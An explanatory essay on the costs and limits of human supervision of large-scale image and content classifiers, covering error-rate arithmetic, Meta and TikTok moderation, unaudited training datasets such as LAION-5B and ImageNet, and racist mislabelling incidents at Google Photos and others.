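# Human supervision of high-volume AI classification, and what goes wrong without it

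## What human supervision means and what it costs per decision

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, post, email or medical scan, to one or more categories. The categories may be as simple as "cat" and "dog" or as serious as "child abuse image" and "harmless". Companies and public bodies use classifiers mostly for judgements that a person could make at a glance but that must be made in enormous numbers, such as labelling the pictures in a photo library, reading house numbers in street photographs, or screening what users upload to a social network. Human supervision means that people check, correct or stop a classifier's decisions. How much supervision a classifier gets depends largely on the cost of each check and the number of decisions.

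Most classifiers learn from examples. Developers collect images, people label each one with the right category, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its output matches those labels as closely as it can. Engineers call this supervised learning. The name is misleading because "supervised" refers to the labels, so a classifier trained on millions of human labels can still run for years without anyone supervising it.

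### Counting the mistakes

A classifier that looks for one category, such as prohibited images, can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless item that it wrongly places in the category, and a false negative is an item in the category that it misses. The table gives invented counts for 100,000 uploaded photographs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 900 | 300 (false negatives) | 1,200 |
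| Harmless | 100 (false positives) | 98,700 | 98,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all items that belong to the category (here 1,200 of 100,000, or 1.2%). Recall is the share of those items that the classifier finds (900 of 1,200, or 75%). Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the category (900 of 1,000, or 90%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags (100 of 98,800, or about 0.1%).

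The last two rates describe the same hundred mistakes, which are one in ten of the flagged photographs and one in a thousand of the harmless ones. The choice of denominator can therefore make the same classifier sound alarming or excellent. Precision also tends to fall as the category gets rarer, even if the classifier stays the same. Plain accuracy is even less helpful, because the classifier in the table classifies 99.6% of the photographs correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would still get 98.8% of them right.

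Many classifiers also attach a confidence score to each decision, which estimates how likely it is to be correct. *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2013) gives an idealised example from a Google system that read house numbers. The system estimates how many digits a number has and how likely each digit is in each position. In the example, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the number having three digits, and 0.9 each to the digits 1, 7 and 5. Multiplying the four values gives about 0.66, so the best answer is 175, with a confidence of 66%. The next most likely answers, such as 775, get about 7% each.

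The system acts without human review when its score is above a threshold chosen by the operators, so a score of 66% may or may not be enough. The same program produces both the answer and the score, and the score can be high when the answer is wrong.

### Forms of supervision

The strictest form of supervision is per-item review, in which a person checks every decision before it takes effect. *Is Human In The Loop AI Doomed?* (Bill Franks, Kennesaw State University, 2021) gives two cases where it works well: a doctor confirms a suspected cancer before surgery, and an insurance adjuster finalises a payment that a program has estimated. In both cases, there are few enough decisions and enough time for a person to check each one. Only per-item review can stop any wrong decision in advance, whichever direction the error is in, provided the reviewer notices it.

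Reviewing only selected items is cheaper. People may see only what the classifier flagged, what it was unsure about, or what users reported. Triage is the use of scores to decide which items people will review and in what order. The classifier's decisions on all other items take effect without human review. Even the selected items may be reviewed by a language model instead of a person. By June 2026, language models were handling about half of the review requests at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026).

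An audit sample is a set of past decisions, usually drawn at random, that people check carefully to estimate an error rate. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company measures precision by having people label samples of removed content as violating or not, and it reports the result as a range with 95% confidence. Labellers make mistakes too, so two people may judge the same item, with a third to settle disagreements.

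Auditing a random sample takes little work. If about 10% of removals are wrong, estimating that rate to within one percentage point requires about 3,460 items by the standard formula, 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.01². The sample size is nearly the same whether the company removed a million items or a billion. At five seconds an item, the audit takes under five hours. Rare errors require larger samples. In the table above, 300 of the 99,000 unflagged photographs, or 0.3%, are prohibited. To estimate that rate to within a tenth of its value, auditors would have to look at about 126,000 unflagged photographs, which would take about 175 hours, still little for a large company.

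The estimate depends on how consistently reviewers label the samples, though. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which altered how people labelled the samples. An audit also measures how often the system errs but corrects almost none of the errors by itself, because wrong decisions outside the sample remain in place.

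Appeals come last in the sequence, when someone affected by a decision asks for another review. They direct attention to cases that somebody cares about, but only after the harm has begun, and only if the person notices and objects. They also mostly catch harmless photographs that were wrongly removed, because someone whose prohibited photograph was allowed has no reason to appeal.

### Why checking can cost as much as doing

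For a task with many items, let *h* be the cost of having a person judge one item, *m* the cost of having a machine judge it, and *r* the cost of having a person check the machine's answer. Doing the work by hand costs *h* per item, and automating it with per-item review costs *m* + *r*. The saving per item is *h* − *m* − *r*, which depends mainly on how *r* compares with *h*.

Checking some kinds of work is much faster than doing it. An adjuster, for example, can approve a sensible damage estimate faster than she can draw one up. But when a person can judge a photograph at a glance, checking the machine's answer takes the same glance. Then *r* is about equal to *h*, and the saving disappears or becomes a small loss because the machine also costs money. If people check only a fraction *f* of the items, the cost per item is *m* + *f* × *r*. With a cheap machine, the saving is then roughly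 1 − *f*, the share of decisions that nobody looks at.

A task is worth automating when its judgements are quick, alike and numerous, but those same features mean that automation saves little if a person checks every judgement. Some review methods reduce *r* slightly. Confirming that a sign reads 175 takes less time than typing the number, and a reviewer can scan a page of thumbnails faster than she can open each picture. But these reductions are too small to make full checking worthwhile for billions of items.

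Google dealt with this more than a decade ago, when it wanted the house numbers in hundreds of millions of panoramic street photographs so that it could place addresses on its maps. Human operators had already typed in tens of millions of numbers, and Google used their work to train a program to do the same job. On that collection, the program got the entire number right 91% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues put a human operator's accuracy at about 98%, so the program was less accurate than the people it was meant to relieve.

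Google researchers raised the system's confidence threshold until the answers above it were 98% correct, rather than have someone check each answer. This left them with 89% of the images. They could discard the other 11% or pass them to paid operators. Discarding them was tolerable because the same building usually appears in several photographs. With this method the system transcribed close to 100 million house numbers worldwide, and it could transcribe all the numbers in France in less than an hour on Google's computers.

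At 98% accuracy, about two million of 100 million numbers are wrong, enough to send many drivers to the wrong address. Human operators with the same accuracy would make about as many mistakes, and the work would take them about 139,000 hours, assuming five seconds per number. When the human standard is itself imperfect and the machine meets it, the lack of per-item review is not an argument against using the machine.

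When the accuracy threshold was raised from 98% to 99%, the system could keep only 83% of the images. On 100 million similar images, the stricter setting would cut wrong entries from about 1.8 million to about 0.8 million, but it would leave six million more images for people to transcribe or for nobody to use. At five seconds each, transcribing them would take about 8,300 hours. The operators would get some of them wrong too, probably more than their usual 2%, since these images are harder. Even so, choosing which images people see in this way would greatly reduce errors for a modest amount of labour.

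### The arithmetic for a large platform

Social networks work at a much larger scale. In its March 2026 report, Meta put the content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter at "hundreds of billions" of pieces. The company gives no exact number, so the calculation here assumes 300 billion items and five seconds of review for each. Five seconds is more than enough for a holiday photo, but far too little for a video or for a joke in a dialect the reviewer only half understands.

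On those assumptions, looking at every item once takes 1.5 trillion seconds, or about 417 million hours. A reviewer who works 35 hours a week works 455 hours in a 13-week quarter. Her review capacity, the number of items she can examine properly in that time, is about 328,000, so the company would need some 916,000 reviewers. That figure leaves out holidays, training, second opinions and managers.

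At an assumed wage of 15 dollars an hour, having a person glance once at everything Meta's users produce would cost about 6.3 billion dollars a quarter, or 25 billion a year. Wallace gives Meta's revenue for 2025 as 201 billion dollars, so wages alone would take about an eighth of it. A very rich company could in principle pay this, but almost all of the money would go toward looking at harmless material, since Meta by its own account removes less than 1% of what its users produce.

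Reviewing only the removals would take a large workforce, but one that a company could hire. According to Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications*, the company removed over 790 million pieces of content on Facebook in the first quarter of 2025, counting ordinary user posts for which it could send a notice. Spending five seconds on each would take about 1.1 million hours, the work of roughly 2,400 reviewers. Spending thirty seconds on each would take about 14,500 reviewers. They would see none of the prohibited material that the system had let through.

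Meta first reported in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that, of all the content produced that quarter, it had removed less than 1% for breaking its rules and less than 0.1% incorrectly. In its March 2026 report, it repeated the figure of less than 0.1% and said that the rate of mistakes had stayed steady in the fourth quarter, except for a very brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives.

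Assuming 300 billion items, an error rate of less than 0.1% allows up to 300 million wrong removals in three months. The real number seems to be well below that ceiling. *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, an article by Nightingale for the conservative outlet The Post Millennial, reports counts from Meta's data for the third quarter of 2025 of more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Together they make about 53 million, or somewhat under 0.02% of the assumed total.

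The percentage is a share of everything users produced, including the many posts that no system flagged for removal, so it cannot show how far to trust a removal. In the invented table, the 100 wrongly flagged photographs are 0.1% of all uploads, and precision is 90%. If the classifier had flagged only 110 photographs, 100 of them harmless, the wrong flags would still be 0.1% of all uploads, but precision would be 9%.

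Meta gives precision elsewhere in its reports. In the third quarter of 2025 it was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, which Meta described as about one wrong removal in ten. The statement of March 2026 left that out. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the most recent edition, covers the first half of 2026 and gives around 91% for Facebook and around 92% for Instagram. Its key takeaways no longer mention the 0.1%. By Meta's own measurements, precision has improved somewhat on Instagram, but close to one removal in eleven or twelve is still a mistake.

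Even these better figures cover removals by human reviewers as well as by machines, so they don't show the classifiers' own precision. They also average across kinds of violation that differ greatly in volume. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) reports that the company acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. If 300 million spam removals had a precision of 92%, and half of 8 million incitement removals were wrong, the overall precision would be about 91%. Nobody could tell from that figure that four million posts about wars, protests or crime had been wrongly removed. Meta is aware of the problem, and when it counts its false positives, it measures precision separately for each kind of violation before adding up the results.

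The number of wrong removals also depends on how much the company removes. Social Media Today, a trade publication, pointed out that Meta was bound to make fewer mistakes once it removed far less content, and that users might see more harmful material as a result. Precision and the count of false positives are both based only on removals, so neither measures false negatives.

### Which errors justify a look

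As a rule of thumb, a check is worth making if it costs less than the harm a wrong decision would do, multiplied by the chance that the decision is wrong and the reviewer would notice. A five-second check at 15 dollars an hour costs about two cents. If one decision in a thousand is an error the reviewer would notice, the check is worth making when an error does more than about 21 dollars' worth of harm. If the rate is one in a million, the harm has to exceed about 21,000 dollars.

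Much of what classifiers do needs little supervision. If a photo library files a picture of a lake under "sea", its owner comes to no harm and can correct the label if she notices. In the Kennesaw State University article, Franks makes the same point about the offers that websites show visitors, where a mistake does so little harm that nobody needs to watch. Minor errors that are easy to reverse need an occasional audit at most, and closer supervision would waste reviewers who could be useful elsewhere.

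The result is different for removals from a social network. If one in ten is wrong, a two-cent check is worth paying for when a wrong removal does more than about 21 cents of harm on average, which it very likely does. The company may still understandably decline, because it pays the reviewer's wage while most of the harm falls on the user. The rule of thumb therefore favors the check when it counts harm to everyone, but may not when it counts only harm to the company.

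The hardest cases combine a very low error rate with very grave harm, as when a company reports a parent to the police over a harmless picture of a child. Even one such error in a million can justify a careful review, which will have to last much longer than five seconds. Franks sees the main danger in decisions that combine high impact, speed and volume, and he concludes that people should monitor the performance of the whole system and keep a switch to turn it off. His leading example is the self-driving car, which cannot wait for anybody's approval. A report to the police can usually wait a few minutes, so the argument from speed is weaker for photographs than for cars, leaving the argument from volume. Monitoring the whole system would show the operators roughly how often it makes such errors, but not which parents it has wrongly flagged.

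## Training images that nobody inspected

Supervision can fail before a classifier makes its first decision, because there are too many training images for people to inspect each one, just as there are too many uploads. Researchers who need millions of labelled photographs rarely take or label them themselves. They search for a list of words or crawl the web, download the pictures they find, and label each one with the search term that found it or the caption beside it. Programs then remove duplicates and other obvious rubbish, and people inspect a small part of what remains or none of it.

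Many of the labels are wrong. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami et al., 2019) cites an estimate that the image search engines of the 2000s were only about 10% accurate. Developers accept some wrong labels because a large number of images can make up for them. If the pictures labelled "beach" include some car parks, cats and menus, those mistakes have little in common, and the training procedure will mostly pick up the sand and water that the correct pictures share. But adding more images doesn't correct errors that all lean the same way, and it doesn't help when the label itself is a slur.

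### 80 Million Tiny Images

In *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman tested how much a very large number of images could improve object recognition. They took all 75,846 non-abstract nouns in WordNet, a database of English words compiled by psychologists and linguists at Princeton University, and automatically searched for each one on seven image search engines. In eight months they collected about 97 million pictures. Removing blank images and duplicates under the same word left 79,302,017 pictures for 75,062 words. They shrank each picture to 32 by 32 pixels to save storage and labeled it with the search word.

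Torralba and colleagues knew that the pictures often had nothing to do with the words, and they labelled pictures of 78 kinds of animal by hand to measure how often. They considered existing methods for weeding out unrelated pictures impractical for such a large collection, but they showed that a program could recognise objects reasonably well despite the mismatches. The collection worked by that standard, and it stayed in circulation for about twelve years.

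Prabhu and Birhane (2020) reported in *Large image datasets* that the collection's labels included racist and misogynistic slurs, which came from WordNet along with the other nouns. They noted that nobody had audited the collection before. According to VentureBeat, nearly 2,000 pictures were labeled with the N-word, other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester", and some pictures had been taken up women's skirts. The collection's creators estimated that 23% of its pictures, or about 18 million, had people in them.

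The creators apologised, withdrew the collection for good and asked other researchers to delete their copies. According to their statement, reprinted in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), they did not clean it instead because it held 80 million images, each so small that people can have trouble making out what it shows. Even inspecting them all by hand could not guarantee that every offensive image would be removed.

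This argument holds for the pictures. Looking at each one for five seconds would take about 110,000 hours and cost about 1.7 million dollars at 15 dollars an hour, and reviewers would still miss things at that resolution. But it doesn't explain the slurs, which were in the list of words. At five seconds per word, one person could read all 75,062 words in about 104 hours, or three weeks' work, and deleting a word removes every picture filed under it.

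### ImageNet's categories of people

ImageNet also took its categories from WordNet, but its creators paid people to check the pictures. The full collection has about 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories, and it played a large part in the rise of modern image recognition. The team downloaded over 160 million candidate pictures and hired more than 50,000 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a term such as "Burmese cat", its definition and a set of candidates, and clicked on the pictures that matched. The team added a picture to the collection once enough workers agreed that it matched.

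About ten years later, a group that included two of ImageNet's original creators reviewed its 2,832 categories of people. Yang and colleagues report that twelve graduate students marked 1,593 of them as unsafe. Some were slurs or obscenities. Others, such as words for a religion or a sexual orientation, can cause offence when someone applies them to a stranger's photograph. The 1,593 unsafe categories held 600,040 pictures. The original team had tried to prevent this in 2009 by dropping every word that WordNet's definition called offensive, derogatory, pejorative or a slur, but WordNet had not marked every offensive word.

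The paid workers could not catch the rest, because the task gave them the word and asked only whether a picture matched it. A worker deciding whether a photograph shows a philanthropist could click on it or leave it, but could not object that no photograph could show such a thing. People also tend to say yes to such questions. When other workers rated how easily each of the 1,239 remaining words brought an image to mind, only 158 words scored at least 4 out of 5.

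For many of the others, the workers had agreed on a stereotype. The pictures under "Bahamian" mostly showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Search engines had returned the most distinctive pictures, and the workers had confirmed them. Requiring several workers to agree protects against carelessness, but not against an assumption they all share.

The team suspended downloads of the full collection in January 2019 and announced in March 2021 that it had removed 2,702 of the 2,832 categories (ImageNet, 2021). Other collections kept copies of the old list. Prabhu and Birhane found at least 315 of the 1,593 rejected categories still in use in ML-Images, a collection of 18 million pictures from the Chinese company Tencent.

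The damage was probably smaller than these numbers suggest, because most research used a subset of 1,000 categories made for an annual competition. Only three of those describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. But even harmless categories can produce insults when a classifier applies an ordinary word to the wrong picture, as Google Photos did in 2015.

### LAION-5B

LAION-5B has no short list of categories to read through, because each image has its own caption. The nonprofit LAION assembled the dataset from more than five billion links to pictures on the open web, including social media. Developers have used it mainly to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion, but images collected this way are just as hard to inspect when they are used to train classifiers. Looking at each picture for five seconds would take about seven million hours and cost more than 100 million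 dollars.

There were early warnings. Fortune (2023) reports that Google trained its image generator Imagen on a LAION collection, then decided in 2022 not to release it after an audit of the data turned up pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers in online forums were pointing out child abuse images from April 2023. 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders discussed the possibility that their collections contained such images.

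David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studies online abuse, began his search in September 2023, after another researcher noticed suspicious keywords in the image descriptions. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes the methods he combined. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool, compares a digital fingerprint of each picture with those of known abuse images, and can recognise slightly altered copies. A stricter fingerprint finds only exact copies of a file. Thiel also searched for pictures that closely resembled those already found, and used classifiers to pick out further candidates.

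The researchers did not view the abuse images. They sent their matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. Gizmodo reports 3,226 suspected cases, and MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports at least 1,008 confirmed ones. Both figures are minimums because the team examined only part of the collection, as SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) notes.

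An audit sample would very likely have missed these images. If the 3,226 suspected images were the only ones, they would make up about one in 1.5 million, and a random sample of 100,000 would have a 94% chance of containing none. Automatic matching against lists of known images can cover an entire collection, and people are needed only to confirm the matches. The Stanford group recommends it for all future collections. The failure at LAION was therefore more the lack of an effective automatic check than a shortage of reviewers, though matching finds only images that somebody has already catalogued.

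LAION took the collection offline just before the report came out. Gupta (2024) found that LAION's homepage was still announcing a safety review in January 2024. In August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, without the links that child protection organisations had identified. The new version does not change models that developers have already trained or copies that people made earlier. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full set of images would have abuse material unless they had taken extraordinary steps to keep it out.

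### Wrong labels in the test sets

Ordinary mistakes, such as labelling a picture of one dog breed as another, are much more common and usually much less harmful. They matter most in test sets, the labelled images that developers hold back to measure how well a finished classifier works. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes the validation set of 50,000 images that ImageNet's competition has for this purpose. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated that more than 6% of the set's labels, over 3,000, were wrong. A classifier that got every picture right would score less than 94% on a test with that many errors, and one that scored higher would have to be repeating some of the labellers' mistakes.

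Other researchers judged about 10% of the competition's labels to be wrong or ambiguous. When they showed people the original label next to the answer of a leading classifier from 2020, people tended to prefer the classifier's answer, even though it had learned from ImageNet's own labels. The classifier had become more reliable than those labels because their scattered errors had largely cancelled out in training.

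A newer measurement comes from TikTok, where the judgements are harder than identifying a dog. In *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an F1 score of 0.73 for the company's human labels of sexually suggestive videos. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, so labellers with 73% on both would get this score. It isn't directly comparable with ImageNet's 6%, but it is a modest standard for a machine to meet.

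### Models that label the training data

TikTok labels about 200,000 videos a day to train its classifiers and to measure how common various violations are. A person needs 35 to 80 seconds per video, so labeling each one once by hand would take roughly 2,000 to 4,500 hours of work a day. The company now uses large models that process both images and text for part of this work. The simplest takes less than two seconds per video. A slower version, which can reread the guidelines, compare the video with earlier examples and enlarge part of a frame, takes 10 to 30 seconds.

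In Chen and colleagues' system, the model estimates how likely a video is to break a given rule. If the estimate is above an upper threshold or below a lower one, the system accepts the label automatically, and the rest of the videos go to a person. If that person disagrees with the model, a second person casts the deciding vote. For more subjective rules, where two people used to label each video independently, the model replaces one of them. Chen and colleagues decided against adding a second model as a voter because it would often give the same label as the first, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that the label was right.

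Quality staff check a sample of automatically accepted labels, at the same rate as they check human labels. The company sets the thresholds so that the model labels as many videos as possible without overall quality falling below that of human labelling alone. With these thresholds, human work fell by 27% for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for misleading or otherwise improper promotion.

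Some groups can get worse results even when average quality is equal. Chen and colleagues tested the slower model on sexually suggestive content in the five largest language groups, which they do not name. Its F1 score ranged from 72.4% to 79.1%. In the weakest group, the false positive rate was 13.2%, against 8.6% overall, so a harmless video in that language was about one and a half times as likely as average to get the wrong label. Chen and colleagues warn that a model may mistake regional dress or slang for a violation, and they have added examples from more regions to reduce the risk.

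About half the videos in this test broke the rule, so the model's precision of 88% is higher than it would be in ordinary use. Only about 10% of videos were violations in the data that TikTok used to train its simpler labelling model. If the slower model labelled 1,000 videos with that share of violations, at the same error rates, it would find about 68 of the 100 violations and wrongly mark about 77 of the 900 harmless videos, so more than half of its positive labels would be wrong. At the weakest group's false positive rate, it would wrongly mark about 119. Accepting only confident labels should improve these figures, but Chen and colleagues do not break down the automatically accepted labels by language.

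Chen and colleagues stress that the labels alone do not cause the platform to remove a video or show it to fewer people. A separate system, with its own review and appeals, makes those decisions, so a single wrong label is nearly harmless. A consistent error is more serious, because the labels train the smaller classifiers that screen videos on the platform. If the labelling model keeps treating a style of dress as sexual, those classifiers can learn to do the same. The company's estimates of how common violations are would not expose the mistake, since they rely on the same labels. Only a reviewer who knows the dress would notice, and a sample drawn from all videos may include few from a small language group. Chen and colleagues say that they must do a broader audit, covering combinations of such groups, before they let the system accept a larger share of labels on its own.

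## Offensive labels that testing before release did not find

Before releasing a classifier, a company can run it on pictures it chooses and have people check the results. This is the last chance to find a consistent error before users do. In 2015, Google released a photo app that made an error anyone would have recognised at a glance, and a user found it within weeks.

### Google Photos in 2015

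Google released Photos as a separate app in May 2015. A classifier labelled what was in the pictures people stored in the app, and the labels appeared automatically. Users could search their libraries for "beach" or open a ready-made folder of beach pictures.

On 28 June, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer in Brooklyn, noticed that the app had sorted his pictures into categories. According to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015), it had correctly recognised his brother's graduation but had put photographs of Alciné and a friend at a concert in a folder called "Gorillas". Both of them are Black, and racists have compared Black people to apes for centuries. Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter. In another tweet, which a news report in the AI Incident Database reproduces, he said the app did this only to his pictures with that friend.

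Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, replied about two hours later and asked for permission to examine the data in Alciné's account, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. After the first fix, a search for "gorilla" still brought up two photographs. Zunger explained in tweets collected in Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces* that the app should no longer make folders with that label, but that searches could still return pictures in which the system had not detected a face. The fix therefore seems to have relied on face detection to suppress the label, and face detection failed on some of the same pictures.

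Google then stopped applying the label to any picture. WNYC reported that the solution came 14 hours after Alciné's tweet. Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry", and Zunger promised longer-term fixes, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces and a list for each language of words to be careful about in photos of people. NDTV's *Google App Mislabels Black People as Gorillas* described the removal of gorillas from labels and searches as temporary.

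### The block on apes and monkeys since 2015

The block was still in place more than two years later. For WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), reporters searched a collection of 40,000 pictures that included many animals. Google Photos found pandas and poodles but returned no results for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Searches for "baboon", "gibbon", "marmoset" and "orangutan" worked. The reporters also uploaded 20 photographs of chimpanzees and gorillas, and found some of them by searching for "forest", "jungle" or "zoo". Google confirmed that it was blocking the four terms.

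*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (The New York Times, 2023) tested search in four companies' apps on 44 pictures of people, animals and everyday objects. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees, monkeys, baboons or orangutans. Searches for baboons and orangutans had worked in 2018, so Google seems to have widened the block since then. A Google spokesman said the company had decided the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

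Apple's app also recognised most animals but almost no primates. It returned a result for "gorilla" only when the word was in the picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Both apps could find lemurs, which look much less like people. Microsoft's OneDrive found no animals, and Amazon Photos returned a mixture of primates for a gorilla search.

Apple would not comment, but its app had probably recognised the animals and suppressed their labels. In a 2019 post on Apple's support forum, *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device*, an iPhone user reported that a search for "animals" returned all his animal pictures, including monkeys, while "monkey" returned none. The New York Times found similar evidence for Google Lens, which searches the web with a photograph. The tool did not name a gorilla, but it displayed pictures of other gorillas as visual matches.

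It is less certain whether the block is still in place in 2026, because nobody seems to have published a test of these searches since 2023. Museum of Failure's undated page *Google PHOTOS* states that the block was still there nearly a decade after the incident, but describes no test. A failed search would also be weaker evidence of a block than it used to be, because Google has added Ask Photos, a search feature that uses its Gemini model. Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, reports complaints that its results are often wrong.

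Google appears to be blocking other words too. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) relays a user's report from August that searches for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" and "joints" returned nothing in either Ask Photos or the older search, while "hemp" brought up the pictures he wanted. Google has given no sign of lifting the block on gorillas, so it is probably still in place.

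### Flickr, Facebook and Google Vision

Google had a public warning before Alciné's tweet. The photo site Flickr, which Yahoo then owned, introduced automatic tags in May 2015, and Cult of Mac reported that nobody checked the tags before they went live. By 21 May, CNNMoney (2015) had reported that Flickr had tagged a portrait of a Black man as "ape" and "animal", and photographs of concentration camps as "sport" and "jungle gym". Flickr left much of the checking to the people whose pictures it had mislabelled. It removed some tags from its vocabulary and told users that the system would learn when they deleted bad ones, according to Privacy International's *Image recognition software fails at automated tagging*.

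Facebook made a similar mistake in 2021. It showed viewers of a video of white people confronting Black men an automatic prompt asking whether they wanted to keep seeing videos about primates. A former employee posted a screenshot after a friend saw the prompt. The *Daily Mail* had uploaded the video in June 2020, more than a year earlier, though the prompt may have been newer. Michigan Public's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* reports that Facebook called it an "unacceptable error" and switched off the whole feature that recommended topics.

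A wrong label can also make someone look dangerous. In April 2020, the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch tested Google Vision, a service that labels images for other companies' software. AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* reports that Google Vision labelled a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer as "gun". When the testers laid a salmon-coloured patch over the hand and changed nothing else, the label became "monocular". Three days later, the "gun" label had disappeared.

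Google apologised, but said it had found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones and no evidence of systematic bias. Agathe Balayn, a doctoral researcher at Delft University of Technology, tried several more pictures and thought the mislabelling might be an ordinary inaccuracy. She added that nobody could call the system biased without more rigorous testing. The altered picture shows that the colour of the hand could change the label, but not how often that happens or whether dark-skinned people get the "gun" label more often than others.

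### How many pictures a test needs

A test that finds no errors still leaves room for rare ones, and simple arithmetic shows how much room. Suppose a classifier makes a certain error on a share *p* of all pictures, and people check *n* pictures drawn at random. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which a test without a single error would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*) = 0.05

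*np* = ln 20 ≈ 3, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If testers check 3,000 pictures and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as one in a thousand. To show that it is below one in a million, they have to check about three million pictures without finding an error. At five seconds per picture, this takes about 4,200 hours. At 15 dollars an hour, it costs about 62,500 dollars, which a company like Google can afford.

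But one in a million is a high error rate for a service of this size. According to Google's 2024 announcement *Ask Photos*, users upload more than six billion photos a day. At that volume, one error in a million would produce about 6,000 wrong labels a day, and one in a billion would still produce six. Reviewers would have to check three million pictures to rule out the higher rate and three billion to rule out the lower one, which would take more than four million hours.

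Random testing is especially inefficient when an error affects a small group. Suppose a group of people appears in 1% of all photos and the classifier makes an offensive error on one in 10,000 of those. The overall error rate is then one in a million, so testers who draw from all photos need about three million to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. Only about 30,000 of those photos show the group, so testers who draw only from photos of the group need about 30,000 for the same chance. The targeted test takes about 42 hours and costs about 625 dollars.

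The rule assumes that each picture is an independent trial. Alciné's experience suggests otherwise, because the error kept recurring in pictures of the same friend. Suppose the classifier makes the error with one person in 1,000 from the group, and on a tenth of that person's pictures. The average rate is still one in 10,000. But a test on 30,000 photos of only 100 people would have less than a 10% chance of exposing the error, because probably none of the 100 would be affected. A test on one photo each of 30,000 people would have a 95% chance. A test therefore needs many different people, however many pictures it has of each.

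This makes a company's own staff a poor test group. If 1,000 employees tried the app on pictures of themselves and 2% of them were Black, the chance that at least one employee was among the affected people would be about 2%. Testing pictures of their friends and families would raise that chance somewhat. The 2% share of Black employees is an assumption, but a reasonable one. Kayser-Bril's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* puts the share of Black workers in technical and management roles at both companies in the low single digits, years after the incident.

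Testers also don't have to look at every picture. If they already know that all 30,000 show people, a program can list the ones the classifier labels as animals, and someone can check that handful. But another program must not choose the 30,000 pictures. A collection assembled by face detection would leave out pictures in which the system found no face, and Zunger's tweets suggest that some of the worst errors were among them.

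All of this helps only with errors that somebody has thought of. A test for animal names on pictures of Black people would have caught the labels on Alciné's photos and the portrait on Flickr, but not the labels on photos of concentration camps. Those paired a place with a cheerful word, and nobody could list every such combination. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told WNYC that a machine would need thousands or millions of examples to catch all the different types of errors. People can write tests for the insults they know and add more after each incident. Random checks can find unforeseen errors that are fairly common, but rare ones will still reach users.

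### Why the errors reached users

Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology told The New York Times that the training data contained too few photographs of Black people and that the company had not asked enough employees to test the feature before its release. Others have emphasized automation itself, since Flickr's tags, for example, went public without anyone looking at them first.

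The explanation from training images is plausible, because a classifier that has seen few dark-skinned faces has had little chance to learn what distinguishes them from other dark shapes. Google's promise to improve its recognition of such faces is consistent with this explanation. But the explanation rests mainly on the word of two unnamed insiders, and the errors were not confined to Black people. Flickr also tagged a white woman in face paint as "ape" and "animal". CNNMoney concluded that Flickr's system did not appear to take skin colour into account, but one picture cannot establish that, because the error could affect both Black and white people and still be much more common in one group.

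Kayser-Bril's later test of Apple and Google software also left the cause uncertain. An iPhone had filed pictures of Black people under "Animal". AlgorithmWatch then tried cartoon characters in Google Vision, and for most of them, darkening the skin changed the label from human to animal. Yet a white colleague reported that her iPhone had labelled her children "Animal" too. Kayser-Bril suggests that the training images may have included few Black people, that the people who labelled them may have used racist terms, or that engineers may not have designed the models for fairness. He concludes that nobody can identify the cause without an independent audit.

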